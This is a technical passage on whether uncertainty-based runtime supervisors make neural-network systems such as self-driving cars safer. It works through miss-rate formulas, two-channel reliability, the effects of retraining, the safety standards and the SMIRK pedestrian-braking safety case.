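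A supervisor can also directly predict how much the fallback will help, which is the difference p − q in the extended version of Chow's rule. Bouchard trained one score to predict whether the current model's answer was correct and another to predict how much more likely the next model was to be correct. Both scores used the same numerical representations of the query and the answer. In two-model cascades, the score trained on the difference did better on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points, and was about level on the fifth. Training that score requires labelled examples with answers from both models, so it is easier to use when the fallback is another model than when it is a driver or a set of brakes.

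## The argument that a supervisor reduces risk

The usual argument for a supervisor is that it catches most of the network's failures, so the whole system fails less often than the network would alone. Let λ be the rate at which the network causes failures, and m the share of those failures that the supervisor misses. Then

unhandled failure rate = λ · m

In the SelfOracle example from the previous section, the network caused a failure every 83 hours and the looser setting missed 23% of them. Multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate gives one unhandled failure about every 360 hours.

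According to *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022), m depends on which failures the driving network produces, so it can change when developers retrain the network. The paper therefore describes as "illusory" a solution in which developers measure the monitor's performance in extensive simulations, measure the network's failure rate separately, and multiply the two. The hope was that they could then retrain the network as often as they liked without testing the monitor again.

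To conclude that a supervisor reduces risk, developers need five premises:

- They know the miss rate m for failures that occur in real use.
- Alarms come early enough for the fallback to work.
- The fallback is safe.
- False alarms add less risk than correct alarms remove.
- All of this stays true when developers update the network or conditions change.

### When the product needs independence

The product λ · m is valid even if the supervisor and the network aren't independent. The probability that the network fails and the supervisor misses it is always the probability of a failure times the probability of a miss given a failure. If a supervisor misses 230 of 1,000 real failures, for example, m is 0.23. Any weaknesses the two components share raise m, so their effect is already included in the product.

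When developers estimate m, the share of failures the supervisor misses, from other kinds of failures, they rely on an assumption that may not hold. Suppose a team adds artificial snow to recorded images and finds that the supervisor misses 5% of the resulting failures. To use that 5% on the road, the team has to assume that the supervisor misses real failures just as rarely, whatever caused them.

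An invented example shows how far off the result can be. Here 1% of inputs are hard for both the network and the supervisor:

| | Hard inputs | Other inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Network fails on | 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Supervisor would miss a failure on | 80% | 10% | 10.7% |

A team that forces failures on a random sample of inputs will measure a miss rate of 10.7%. Multiplying this rate by the network's failure rate gives a prediction of unhandled failures on 0.11% of inputs. The true figure is 0.45%, more than four times as high, because half of the network's real failures happen on the hard inputs. The miss rate among real failures is 45%, and multiplying that by the network's failure rate gives the correct figure.

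Artificial failures are probably easier to catch than real ones, so results borrowed from them would probably overstate how well a supervisor works. An autoencoder can easily detect artificial snow because it changes the whole image, but when a network makes a confident mistake on an ordinary image, the image contains nothing unusual to detect. In the ThirdEye experiments, SelfOracle did much worse on faulty networks driving in sunshine than on failures overall.

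Even when a supervisor is tested on real failures, they have to occur in realistic proportions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore base the reliability estimates in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* on the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Aravantinos and Schlicht also argue, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, that developers should list separate faults, such as overlooking a pedestrian or mistaking a car for one, and measure how often the uncertainty score catches each. A supervisor that catches 95% of all errors may still miss most of the cases where the network overlooks a pedestrian.

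### Two-channel systems

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with backup safety systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It has a protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that a demand that is hard for one program is often hard for the other. So if two ordinary channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, engineers can't assume that both fail together on only one in a million.

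For two channels A and B that can both fail, the correct formula is

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities on each particular demand. The covariance is positive if the two channels tend to have trouble with the same demands. In the invented example above, the product is 0.0011 and the covariance is 0.0034, so most of the risk is in the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby point out that engineers usually don't know this term and can't easily estimate it.

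They do find one case in which a simple product is safe. Suppose channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in use, and let p_B now be the probability that it is not perfect. The argument goes like this:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, so it says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
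4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A · p_B.

If channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, which raises the bound to 2 in 100,000.

This result doesn't show that an uncertainty supervisor reduces risk. A single missed failure proves that a supervisor is imperfect, and the driving supervisors in the experiments described earlier all missed some. That makes p_B equal to 1, so the bound is just the failure rate of the network alone. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that any learned model for a real-world task could be "possibly perfect", because failures are too easy to find (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical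 Systems*). Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a supervisor that misses one failure in ten is not close to quasi-perfect.

The factory robot's braking-distance check, described earlier, is a better candidate. Developers could put such a check behind an uncertainty supervisor and claim the product only for the check.

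### Shared blind spots

An uncertainty supervisor usually shares more with its network than Sizewell's two protection systems share with each other. Softmax and surprise scores depend on the network's own values, and *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that networks can be wrong with 100% confidence. Ensembles and autoencoders often learn from the same images as the main network, so a gap in the training data can affect both. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it monitors, so a camera fault reaches both.

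However, sharing parts with the network can also help a supervisor. If the supervisor's alarms were independent of the network's failures, it would flag right and wrong outputs equally often and be useless. With a shared camera, image noise that confuses the network may also raise the score, which helps the supervisor catch the failure. Sharing is harmful when a common cause makes the network fail but leaves the score low. A list of shared parts can help developers look for such causes, but they can't work out the miss rate from it.

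A monitor with its own measurements can still depend on the system it checks, if its alarm is ignored unless that system is classed as failed. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy although it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. A car that suppresses its supervisor's alarms whenever the driving network reports high confidence would have the same weakness.

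### How many failures developers need

Suppose developers collect n independent real failures and the supervisor catches every one. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound on m is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Catching all 265 driving failures in Grewal and colleagues' study would therefore show only that a supervisor's miss rate is below about 1.1%. Failures on the same lap may share a cause, so the supervisor may tend to catch or miss them together. The recordings cover at most 71 laps, and using 71 as the sample size instead of 265 raises the bound to about 4%. If a supervisor missed 16% of 265 independent failures, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 20%.

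To show that a supervisor misses fewer than 0.1% of failures, developers need to observe about 3,000 failures without a miss. At one failure every 83 hours, that takes about 250,000 hours of driving. A network that fails less often would need even longer.

Measuring m this way also doesn't reduce the testing needed. In T hours of driving, the network fails about λT times. If the supervisor handles all these failures, the bound on m is 3/(λT), and multiplying by λ gives an unhandled failure rate of at most 3/T. But T hours without an unhandled failure already support the bound 3/T without an estimate of m. The formula reduces testing only if developers get their failures from a source that takes less effort than driving, such as a simulator, and then they have to show that those failures resemble the real ones.

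Developers can collect some failures more safely in shadow mode, which records the network's outputs without letting them control the car. This works for wrong outputs, such as an overlooked pedestrian, but less well for misbehaviours of the whole car, because the car never follows the network's steering.

Since λ and m are both estimates, their uncertainties add up. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If developers are 95% confident in a bound on λ and 95% confident in a bound on m, they can be at least 90% confident in the product of the two bounds.

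### Late alarms and failed fallbacks

Developers can count an alarm as a miss if it comes too late for the fallback to work. The miss rate then depends on the fallback as well as the supervisor, because some fallbacks need more warning than others.

Monitors that use uncertainty can raise alarms earlier. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) compared two monitors for artificial pancreas systems, which dose insulin automatically. Both used the same network to forecast blood sugar. The monitor that checked only the average forecast gave 0.6 minutes' warning of low blood sugar on average, while the one that also used the forecast's uncertainty gave 23.9 minutes. For high blood sugar, the average warning time rose from 1.9 to 22.2 minutes, but F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, improved only from 0.56 to 0.63. Judging the reduction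 in risk would also require the share of warnings that came too late, which these averages don't show.

If the fallback fails with probability q after a correct alarm, the formula becomes

unhandled failure rate = λ · [m + (1 − m) · q]

With m = 10% and q = 5%, the system fails to handle 14.5% of failures instead of 10%. Estimates of q have the same problem as estimates of m. Brakes work less well on ice, and if the network also fails more often there, a test on dry tarmac gives too low a value for q.

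Terrosi and colleagues avoid estimating m and q separately by measuring coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevents. An alarm followed by a crash therefore counts as a failure of the monitor. They let a simulated car drive until it crashed, then replayed the drive and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. Researchers could use the same method for uncertainty supervisors, although they could not replay a crash on a real road.

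### Accidents caused by false alarms

Let φ be the rate of false alarms and h the chance that one of them causes an accident as serious as the failures the supervisor is meant to prevent. The supervisor reduces risk only if

φ · h < λ · (1 − m) · (1 − q)

The left side is the risk the supervisor adds, and the right side is the risk it removes. In the earlier example, SelfOracle's stricter setting raised about 360 false alarms for each failure it caught. Even with a perfect fallback, it would make the car more dangerous if more than one false alarm in 360 caused such an accident. False alarms seem unlikely to cause accidents that often unless the fallback is emergency braking.

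*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes a measure called "safety gain", which is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without the monitor, over all the conditions the system is designed for. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the monitor does more harm than good. Two further measures cover the remaining hazard and the loss of availability.

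An average value of h can be misleading, because false alarms may be most frequent when they are most dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. The aircraft had rolled at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor classified such rates as physically implausible, attributed them to a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, and that the fault was in the property its designers had chosen to check. A supervisor that flags unfamiliar inputs has a similar weakness, because emergencies often produce unfamiliar inputs.

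Littlewood and Rushby also give a formula for the total risk of a monitored system:

risk ≤ c₁ · (M₁ + F · P₁) + c₂ · (M₂ + R · P₂)

F is the failure rate of the main system, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching those failures. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding false alarms, and R is its false-alarm rate in that case. M₁ and M₂ cover missed failures and false alarms that come from shared parts, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two kinds of error. For an uncertainty supervisor, P₁ and P₂ are both 1. The bound then includes every failure of the main system plus the false alarms, so it is higher than it would be with no monitor. Developers therefore can't use this bound to show that the supervisor reduces risk and have to measure its miss rate instead, but the higher bound doesn't mean that the supervisor increases risk.

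### Retraining the network

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether a monitor's coverage survives retraining. They saved a driving network at five points during its training in the CARLA simulator and paired each version with the same monitor. The monitor used conventional software and laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. It shared no training data, weights or sensors with the network. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, and these are the results for the second and fifth versions:

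| | Normal traffic, second version | Normal traffic, fifth version | Twice the vehicles, second version | Twice the vehicles, fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version clearly drove better, but with the monitor switched on it crashed slightly more often than the second version in normal traffic and 18% more often in heavy traffic. Averaged over four traffic levels, the fifth version with its monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Developers who reused the second version's coverage would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

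Coverage can fall this way without any shared blind spot. Suppose a network causes 100 failures and the supervisor catches 80. The developers retrain on the inputs that raised alarms, which removes 60 of the caught failures and none of the missed ones. The network now causes 40 failures and the supervisor misses 20 of them, so the miss rate has risen from 20% to 50%. If the developers used the old rate, they would predict 8 missed failures instead of 20.

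In this example, the number of unhandled failures stays at 20. More generally, it can't rise if the retrained network fails only in situations where the old one also failed, and the supervisor and fallback respond to those situations as before. The simulated car got worse, so its later version must have had new kinds of failures that the monitor couldn't prevent. Few developers could prove that an update introduces no new failures. If the supervisor uses softmax values or activations, its scores also change with the network.

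Even at its best, the simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and the study followed only one training run. It also left out crashes caused by false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They recommend testing the network and monitor together after every change, which they admit is much more work than testing them separately.

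A change in conditions can have the same effect as retraining. If the share of hard inputs in the invented example rises from 1% to 3%, unhandled failures rise from 0.45% of inputs to about 1.25%, although neither the network nor the supervisor has changed.

### Use outside the planned conditions

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add a term for inputs outside the conditions that the developers planned for. Let f be the failure rate in tests under the planned conditions, d the share of those failures that the supervisor detects, and o the share of inputs that fall outside the planned conditions. Their bound is

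probability of an unhandled failure ≤ f · (1 − o − d) + o

The last term counts every out-of-scope input as an unhandled failure. This is deliberately pessimistic, because inputs can be out of scope in endless ways and nobody can test a representative sample of them.

With f = 0.01, o = 0.001 and d = 0.9, the bound is 0.01 × 0.099 + 0.001, or about 0.002. Without a supervisor it would be about 0.011, so the supervisor cuts it by more than four fifths. But half of what remains comes from out-of-scope use. Raising detection from 90% to 99% lowers the bound only to about 0.0011, and even a supervisor that caught every in-scope failure could not get it below about 0.001. (Strictly, the first term should be f · (1 − o) · (1 − d), because the supervisor's measured detection rate applies only to in-scope inputs. With these values the difference is less than 0.00001.)

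Kläs and colleagues consider a network that recognizes stop signs in Germany. It is allowed to miss a sign without a warning at most 0.2% of the time, and the developers want to be 99.99% confident that it meets this limit. If 0.05% of use is out of scope, for example because the car has crossed into France, the failure rate shown in testing must be below about 0.15%.

A supervisor relaxes this requirement, but by less than its raw results suggest. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the network misses about 200 and the supervisor detects 85 of those, or 42.5%. At 99.99% confidence, the developers can claim a detection rate of only about 30%, which raises the permitted failure rate from 0.15% to 0.21%. If 0.1% of the test labels may be wrong, the permitted rate falls to 0.11%, which more than cancels the gain from the supervisor.

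The formula can also include detection of out-of-scope use. For example, a GPS receiver can detect whether the car is in Germany, and developers can estimate how reliably it does so. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and GPS detects 99% of those cases, the permitted failure rate rises from 0.21% to 0.25%. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but currently consider it questionable to count them in the formula. Developers can measure such a detector's false alarms, but not the share of all possible out-of-scope inputs that it catches. This is a serious limitation for surprise scores and autoencoders, which are used mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs.

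### Guarantees for accepted outputs

Bounding the errors among accepted outputs directly is one way to avoid relying on a miss rate measured elsewhere. Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that groups recorded activations into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, much as Outside-the-Box does. The monitor accepts a live input if its activations fall in a box of examples that the network handled correctly, and rejects it if they fall in a box of the network's mistakes.

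To establish the guarantee, the developers use the known examples inside each box to bound the chance that the network is wrong there. They also bound the chance that a future input falls outside the boxes that the monitor can judge with confidence. The 3/n rule also applies here, but the test examples shouldn't be the ones used to draw the box, because a box drawn around correct outputs will naturally contain few errors.

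Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics for combining the two parts to future work. The result would be a statement that, with high confidence, the error rate under the operational distribution is below some small number. It would cover the monitored network as a whole, so it would not require assuming independence, but it would no longer hold if the network or the mix of inputs changed. Bensalem and colleagues also note that a monitor that rejects everything makes the network safe but useless.

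### Estimates for each driving condition

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, deal with changing conditions by keeping a separate estimate for each combination of weather and light. They tested this on a network that detects people and vehicles in road images. Pooled over all conditions, it found 65.3% of the people, and the large number of examples made that figure look very certain. The separate estimates were less reassuring:

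| Condition | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimated failure rate for each condition starts from a neutral guess of 50%, which has the weight of two observations. Fog at dawn or dusk had 5 failures in 22 observations, so its estimate is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%. The method also reports the initial guess's share of the weight in each estimate, which is 2/24, or about 8%, in that fog and 0.05% on clear days. When the condition is uncertain, the software splits the observation between conditions. If a failure occurs when the chance of rain is 80%, the software adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

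Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector, not to a supervisor, but developers could extend it to both. For each condition s, let π_s be its share of driving, f_s the network's failure rate and m_s the supervisor's miss rate. Then

unhandled failure rate = sum over all conditions of π_s · f_s · m_s

In the invented example, this would give the correct 0.45% even if the team had measured the miss rates on forced failures, as long as those failures were typical within each condition. If winter brought more hard inputs, the team could change the shares π_s and recalculate. However, some dependence would remain within each condition. Herd and colleagues mention that failures may cluster in finer groups, such as people in dark clothing at night.

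The method has other limits. It assumes a constant failure rate within each condition and never discounts old observations, so an estimate can be overconfident after the network's performance has drifted. Each new factor multiplies the number of combinations. The sum omits conditions that nobody thought of, so the out-of-scope term of Kläs and colleagues is still necessary.

Splitting the data also leaves few failures for testing a supervisor in the conditions where it matters most. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector missed only 17 people. Even if a supervisor caught all 17, that would show only that its miss rate is no higher than about 16%. Herd and colleagues suggest either collecting more data in that fog or barring the system from operating in it. Under the second option, driving in that fog becomes out-of-scope use, which counts in full toward the floor unless the car can reliably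 detect that it has entered the fog.

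## Supervisors in safety standards and published safety cases

Engineers used monitors to make machines safer long before they used neural networks, and safety standards have established rules for giving a monitor credit, which means letting developers claim a lower risk because the monitor is there. An uncertainty score fits badly with the rules in IEC 61508, the basic standard for industrial control systems, and ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles. Both standards cover functional safety, which is protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics and software.

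### How functional safety credits a monitor

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ_D, and the checks detect those that occur at a rate λ_DD, then

diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / λ_D

If a sensor fails dangerously once in a million hours and its checks cover 90% of those failures, an undetected dangerous failure occurs once in ten million hours. Both standards grade coverage as low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%).

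Engineers multiply a failure rate by a miss rate for random hardware faults, such as a stuck memory bit. They can list the ways a chip fails, create each fault on purpose and test whether the check detects it. But a network can mistake a traffic cone for a pedestrian without any hardware fault. It will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, and nobody has a complete list of such images. Any measured share of a network's errors that are caught therefore describes only the errors in the test set.

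Engineers could claim ordinary diagnostic coverage of camera faults for an uncertainty score, because they can list and reproduce those faults. The score would still miss some of them. For example, most scores will stay low if the camera freezes on a familiar image of an empty road.

Integrity levels set how reliable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 has four, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A function in continuous use must have a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and below one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. ISO 26262 has levels A to D, called ASILs, which depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Higher levels also require more rigorous development.

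A monitor that carries the safety function must itself meet the required integrity level. The code that compares a score with a threshold is only a few lines long, so developers can easily write it to a high standard. The score is harder to assure, because a learned component that computes it, such as an autoencoder, raises the same doubts as the network it monitors. In the University of York review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical live uses, but acceptable for checking a model before deployment and for systems with a low integrity level.

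ISO 26262 also lets developers divide a requirement between two elements. They can meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements at level B, or with one at level D and another built under ordinary quality management. In both cases, the elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the safety requirement alone. The second option is attractive for neural networks because only the checker would have to meet level D. Softmax and surprise scores are not independent enough to serve as that checker, since they use the network's own values. An autoencoder is more independent, but it only measures whether an image is familiar, so it cannot keep a car from hitting someone by itself.

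### Standards for learned components

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses harm from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a detector that overlooks pedestrians in low sun. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the process from a late draft of the standard. Developers look for scenarios that could lead to hazardous behaviour and change the design if the risk is too high. Adding a supervisor would be one such change. Developers then test the known scenarios and estimate how likely it is that unknown hazardous ones remain. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so detecting adversarial images would do little to help a supervisor meet it.

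ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) is more specific to machine learning. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by hardware faults, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies" of AI components. Its table of contents includes metrics and threshold design under safety requirements, technical safety measures during operation, and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Its scope excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to set a minimum acceptable value for a particular score. ISO published it in December 2024 and has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

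ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies to AI in safety functions generally. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC intend to add requirements in a follow-up series, TS 22440. The report describes designs that include a supervision function that keeps an AI system's behaviour within fixed limits, and a detector that switches to a non-AI backup. Neither design needs an uncertainty score, though the detector could use one.

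UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Developers choose safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the case still holds in service. A supervisor's alarm rate could be one such indicator.

In the second version of its machine-learning guidance, issued in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the planned operating domain and whether outputs stay within the expected performance. The three runway monitors described earlier divide these checks in a similar way. The guidance also mentions switching to a conventional backup to reduce the risk that remains after other assurance work.

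### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues, a group from Swedish research institutes and companies, published its code, data and a complete safety case for its learned component. The system is designed for deliberately easy conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a car travelling at up to 70 km/h.

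The system decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. The radar reports an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds.
2. A small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder rebuilds the part of the image inside the detected box and measures the reconstruction error.
4. If the error is below the threshold and the detection passes some simple plausibility rules (pedestrians don't fly, for example), the car brakes at full power.

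When this supervisor raises an alarm, the car does not brake automatically and leaves the driver to respond, so a false alarm can mean hitting a pedestrian. The supervisor also runs only after the detector has found someone, so it cannot catch pedestrians the detector misses. Borg and colleagues accept these limitations because of their hazard analysis, in which a missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard but one the driver can control by braking. Unnecessary braking, which they call ghost braking, can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

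The team set the autoencoder's threshold at 0.004, roughly the point at which the number of rejected validation images equals the number of images known to be outliers. The outliers were cylinders that the team had placed in the simulated scenes. This rule works well if the cylinders score higher than all the pedestrians, but the threshold depends on how many cylinders the team included. Doubling the number of cylinders would have lowered the threshold, even with the same pedestrians.

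At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also decided that an object rejected once stays rejected, so if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the system will not brake for that person for the rest of the encounter.

An earlier version checked the whole camera image. It looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cylinder changed too little of the image to raise the error much. The final version checks only the detected box, which makes it a poor way to tell whether the car has left its planned conditions.

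### What the supervisor changed

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The people in them were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training. The other objects were cubes and pyramids. A detection counted as false if its box overlapped the real pedestrian too little or was around something else.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
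|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the supervisor brought false detections well below the limit but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Within 80 metres, the supervisor removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, so only a tenth of its rejections were justified.

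This problem had not appeared in the team's earlier internal test, where the supervisor removed 431 false detections and only 20 correct ones. The people in that test wore casual or business-casual clothes, much like the people in the training data.

The construction worker accounts for most of the difference. Of the 2,762 lost detections, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were of him, 203 were of the child and 13 were of the woman. Each figure appeared in the same scripted scenarios, with about 30,700 images per figure at that distance, so the system missed the construction worker in roughly 8% of his images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average over all three figures is well below it. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, but not for the construction worker. Road workers are among the people a car on a country road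 is most likely to meet, and the supervisor seems to have rejected this one because nobody in the training data was dressed like him.

The limit on five-frame sequences also has a problem, because it differs between the written requirement and the results table. The requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while the table allows 3%. With the supervisor, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss, so the system meets the table's limit but not the requirement's. The detector without the supervisor meets both limits.

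Tests of the whole braking system went better. The car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car never braked for the simple shapes, which were tested in 13 scenarios and 13 slightly altered copies. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, 26 runs without a failure show only that ghost braking happens in fewer than about 11% of such encounters, and even that assumes the runs are independent.

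Raising the detector's confidence threshold might also have removed the shapes, perhaps while missing fewer pedestrians. Borg and colleagues plot precision and recall against that threshold but do not test a higher setting as an alternative to the autoencoder.

### Which claims depend on it

Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, independent verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents, 34 in all, and ends in an argument drawn as a tree. A broad claim at the top splits into narrower ones, until each is supported by evidence such as a test report.

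In SMIRK's tree of claims, the claim that the component rejects input unlike its training data depends directly on the supervisor. So does the claim that it meets the limit on false detections, because the detector exceeds that limit without the supervisor. The claim that the system recognizes pedestrians does not need the supervisor, which only worsens the results supporting that claim. The supervisor is probably also needed for a deployment claim that the design sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs and outputs.

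The team wanted to avoid braking for things that aren't people, and requiring the supervisor to reject unfamiliar input is a questionable substitute for that goal. The supervisor can meet the requirement by rejecting a construction worker because he doesn't resemble the training data. Guérin and colleagues' objection to judging supervisors by unfamiliarity also applies here, but in this case the mistake is written into a safety requirement.

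Borg and colleagues conclude that they have sufficient evidence for SMIRK's learned component within its planned conditions. They acknowledge that the simulated scenes contain only what someone scripted, so the objects that should not trigger braking vary far less than on a real road, and that every simple shape had the same radar signature. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and report that their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability.

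The requirements are also expressed as percentages of images. Converting them into dangerous failures per hour, the unit used for integrity levels, would require knowing how often a real car encounters harmless objects on a collision course.

### Uncertainty and causes in automated parking

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines dropout uncertainty with the weather, the light and the quality of the training data to estimate how far a system's safety case can be trusted at a given moment, rather than comparing one score with a threshold. Its example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. A neural network detects obstacles, and the car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

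The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and traces it back through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause it. The tree ends in conditions that sensors can measure, including rain, fog, lighting and speed. Each condition is divided into numerical bands. Heavy rain, for example, means at least 0.77 cm per hour. The tree is then converted into a Bayesian network, in which every event is a variable with a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. An "and" in the fault tree becomes a product of probabilities.

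While the car drives, its sensor readings fix the values of some variables, and the software computes

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

where e stands for the readings and q for the claim in question, for example that the detector is reliable. Suppose the table gives 99% confidence for low dropout variance in dry weather and 85% for the same variance in heavy rain (these numbers are invented). When it starts to rain heavily, confidence falls to 85%, even if the network is as sure of itself as before. This could help with confident errors.

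The result depends on the accuracy of the tables, which domain experts fill in at first and operating or simulation data can refine later. Herd and colleagues instead base their estimates for each kind of weather on counted failures. The measure of data quality is also crude. It is the share of images that show relevant scenarios, so a thousand near-identical pictures of one rainy car park would raise it as much as a thousand different ones.

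The method can also learn the limits of safe operation from simulated drives, but the published example shows why someone should check them. In one set of light and visibility conditions, the learned rules treat the car as outside its safe limits at any speed above about 44 km/h. Another rule treats it as within those limits above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. The two rules contradict each other, and both speeds are too high for a car park.

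Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance implemented the method as a proof-of-concept tool. Before relying on it, developers would have to test whether the detector misses more pedestrians when the computed confidence is low.

### The York review's caveats

Hodge and colleagues studied how unfamiliarity detectors could support a safety case at each stage of development. Their warnings deserve some weight because they see a use for these detectors at nearly every stage, and two of the three researchers helped to write AMLAS.

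They object to papers that treat "familiar" as "safe" and "unfamiliar" as "unsafe". Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but its uncertainty may rise anyway. SMIRK's construction worker is a similar example with worse consequences, because the alarm disables the brakes. Still, an unfamiliar situation matters to a safety case even if nothing goes wrong, because the case's guarantees hold only under the assumed operating conditions.

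The planned conditions and the training data can also differ. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the planned conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite having plenty of data for it. A supervisor that compares images with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the first two kinds of sign, but not the third.

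A detector that is right 99% of the time can still lead to serious hazards in the remaining 1%, so Hodge and colleagues want several overlapping monitors. They also note that most research measures how unfamiliar inputs affect the network, but not the resulting effect on the vehicle or robot. Few papers report how long the detector takes to run, and even fewer give the longest time it could take, which a safety engineer needs to show that an alarm will arrive before the deadline.

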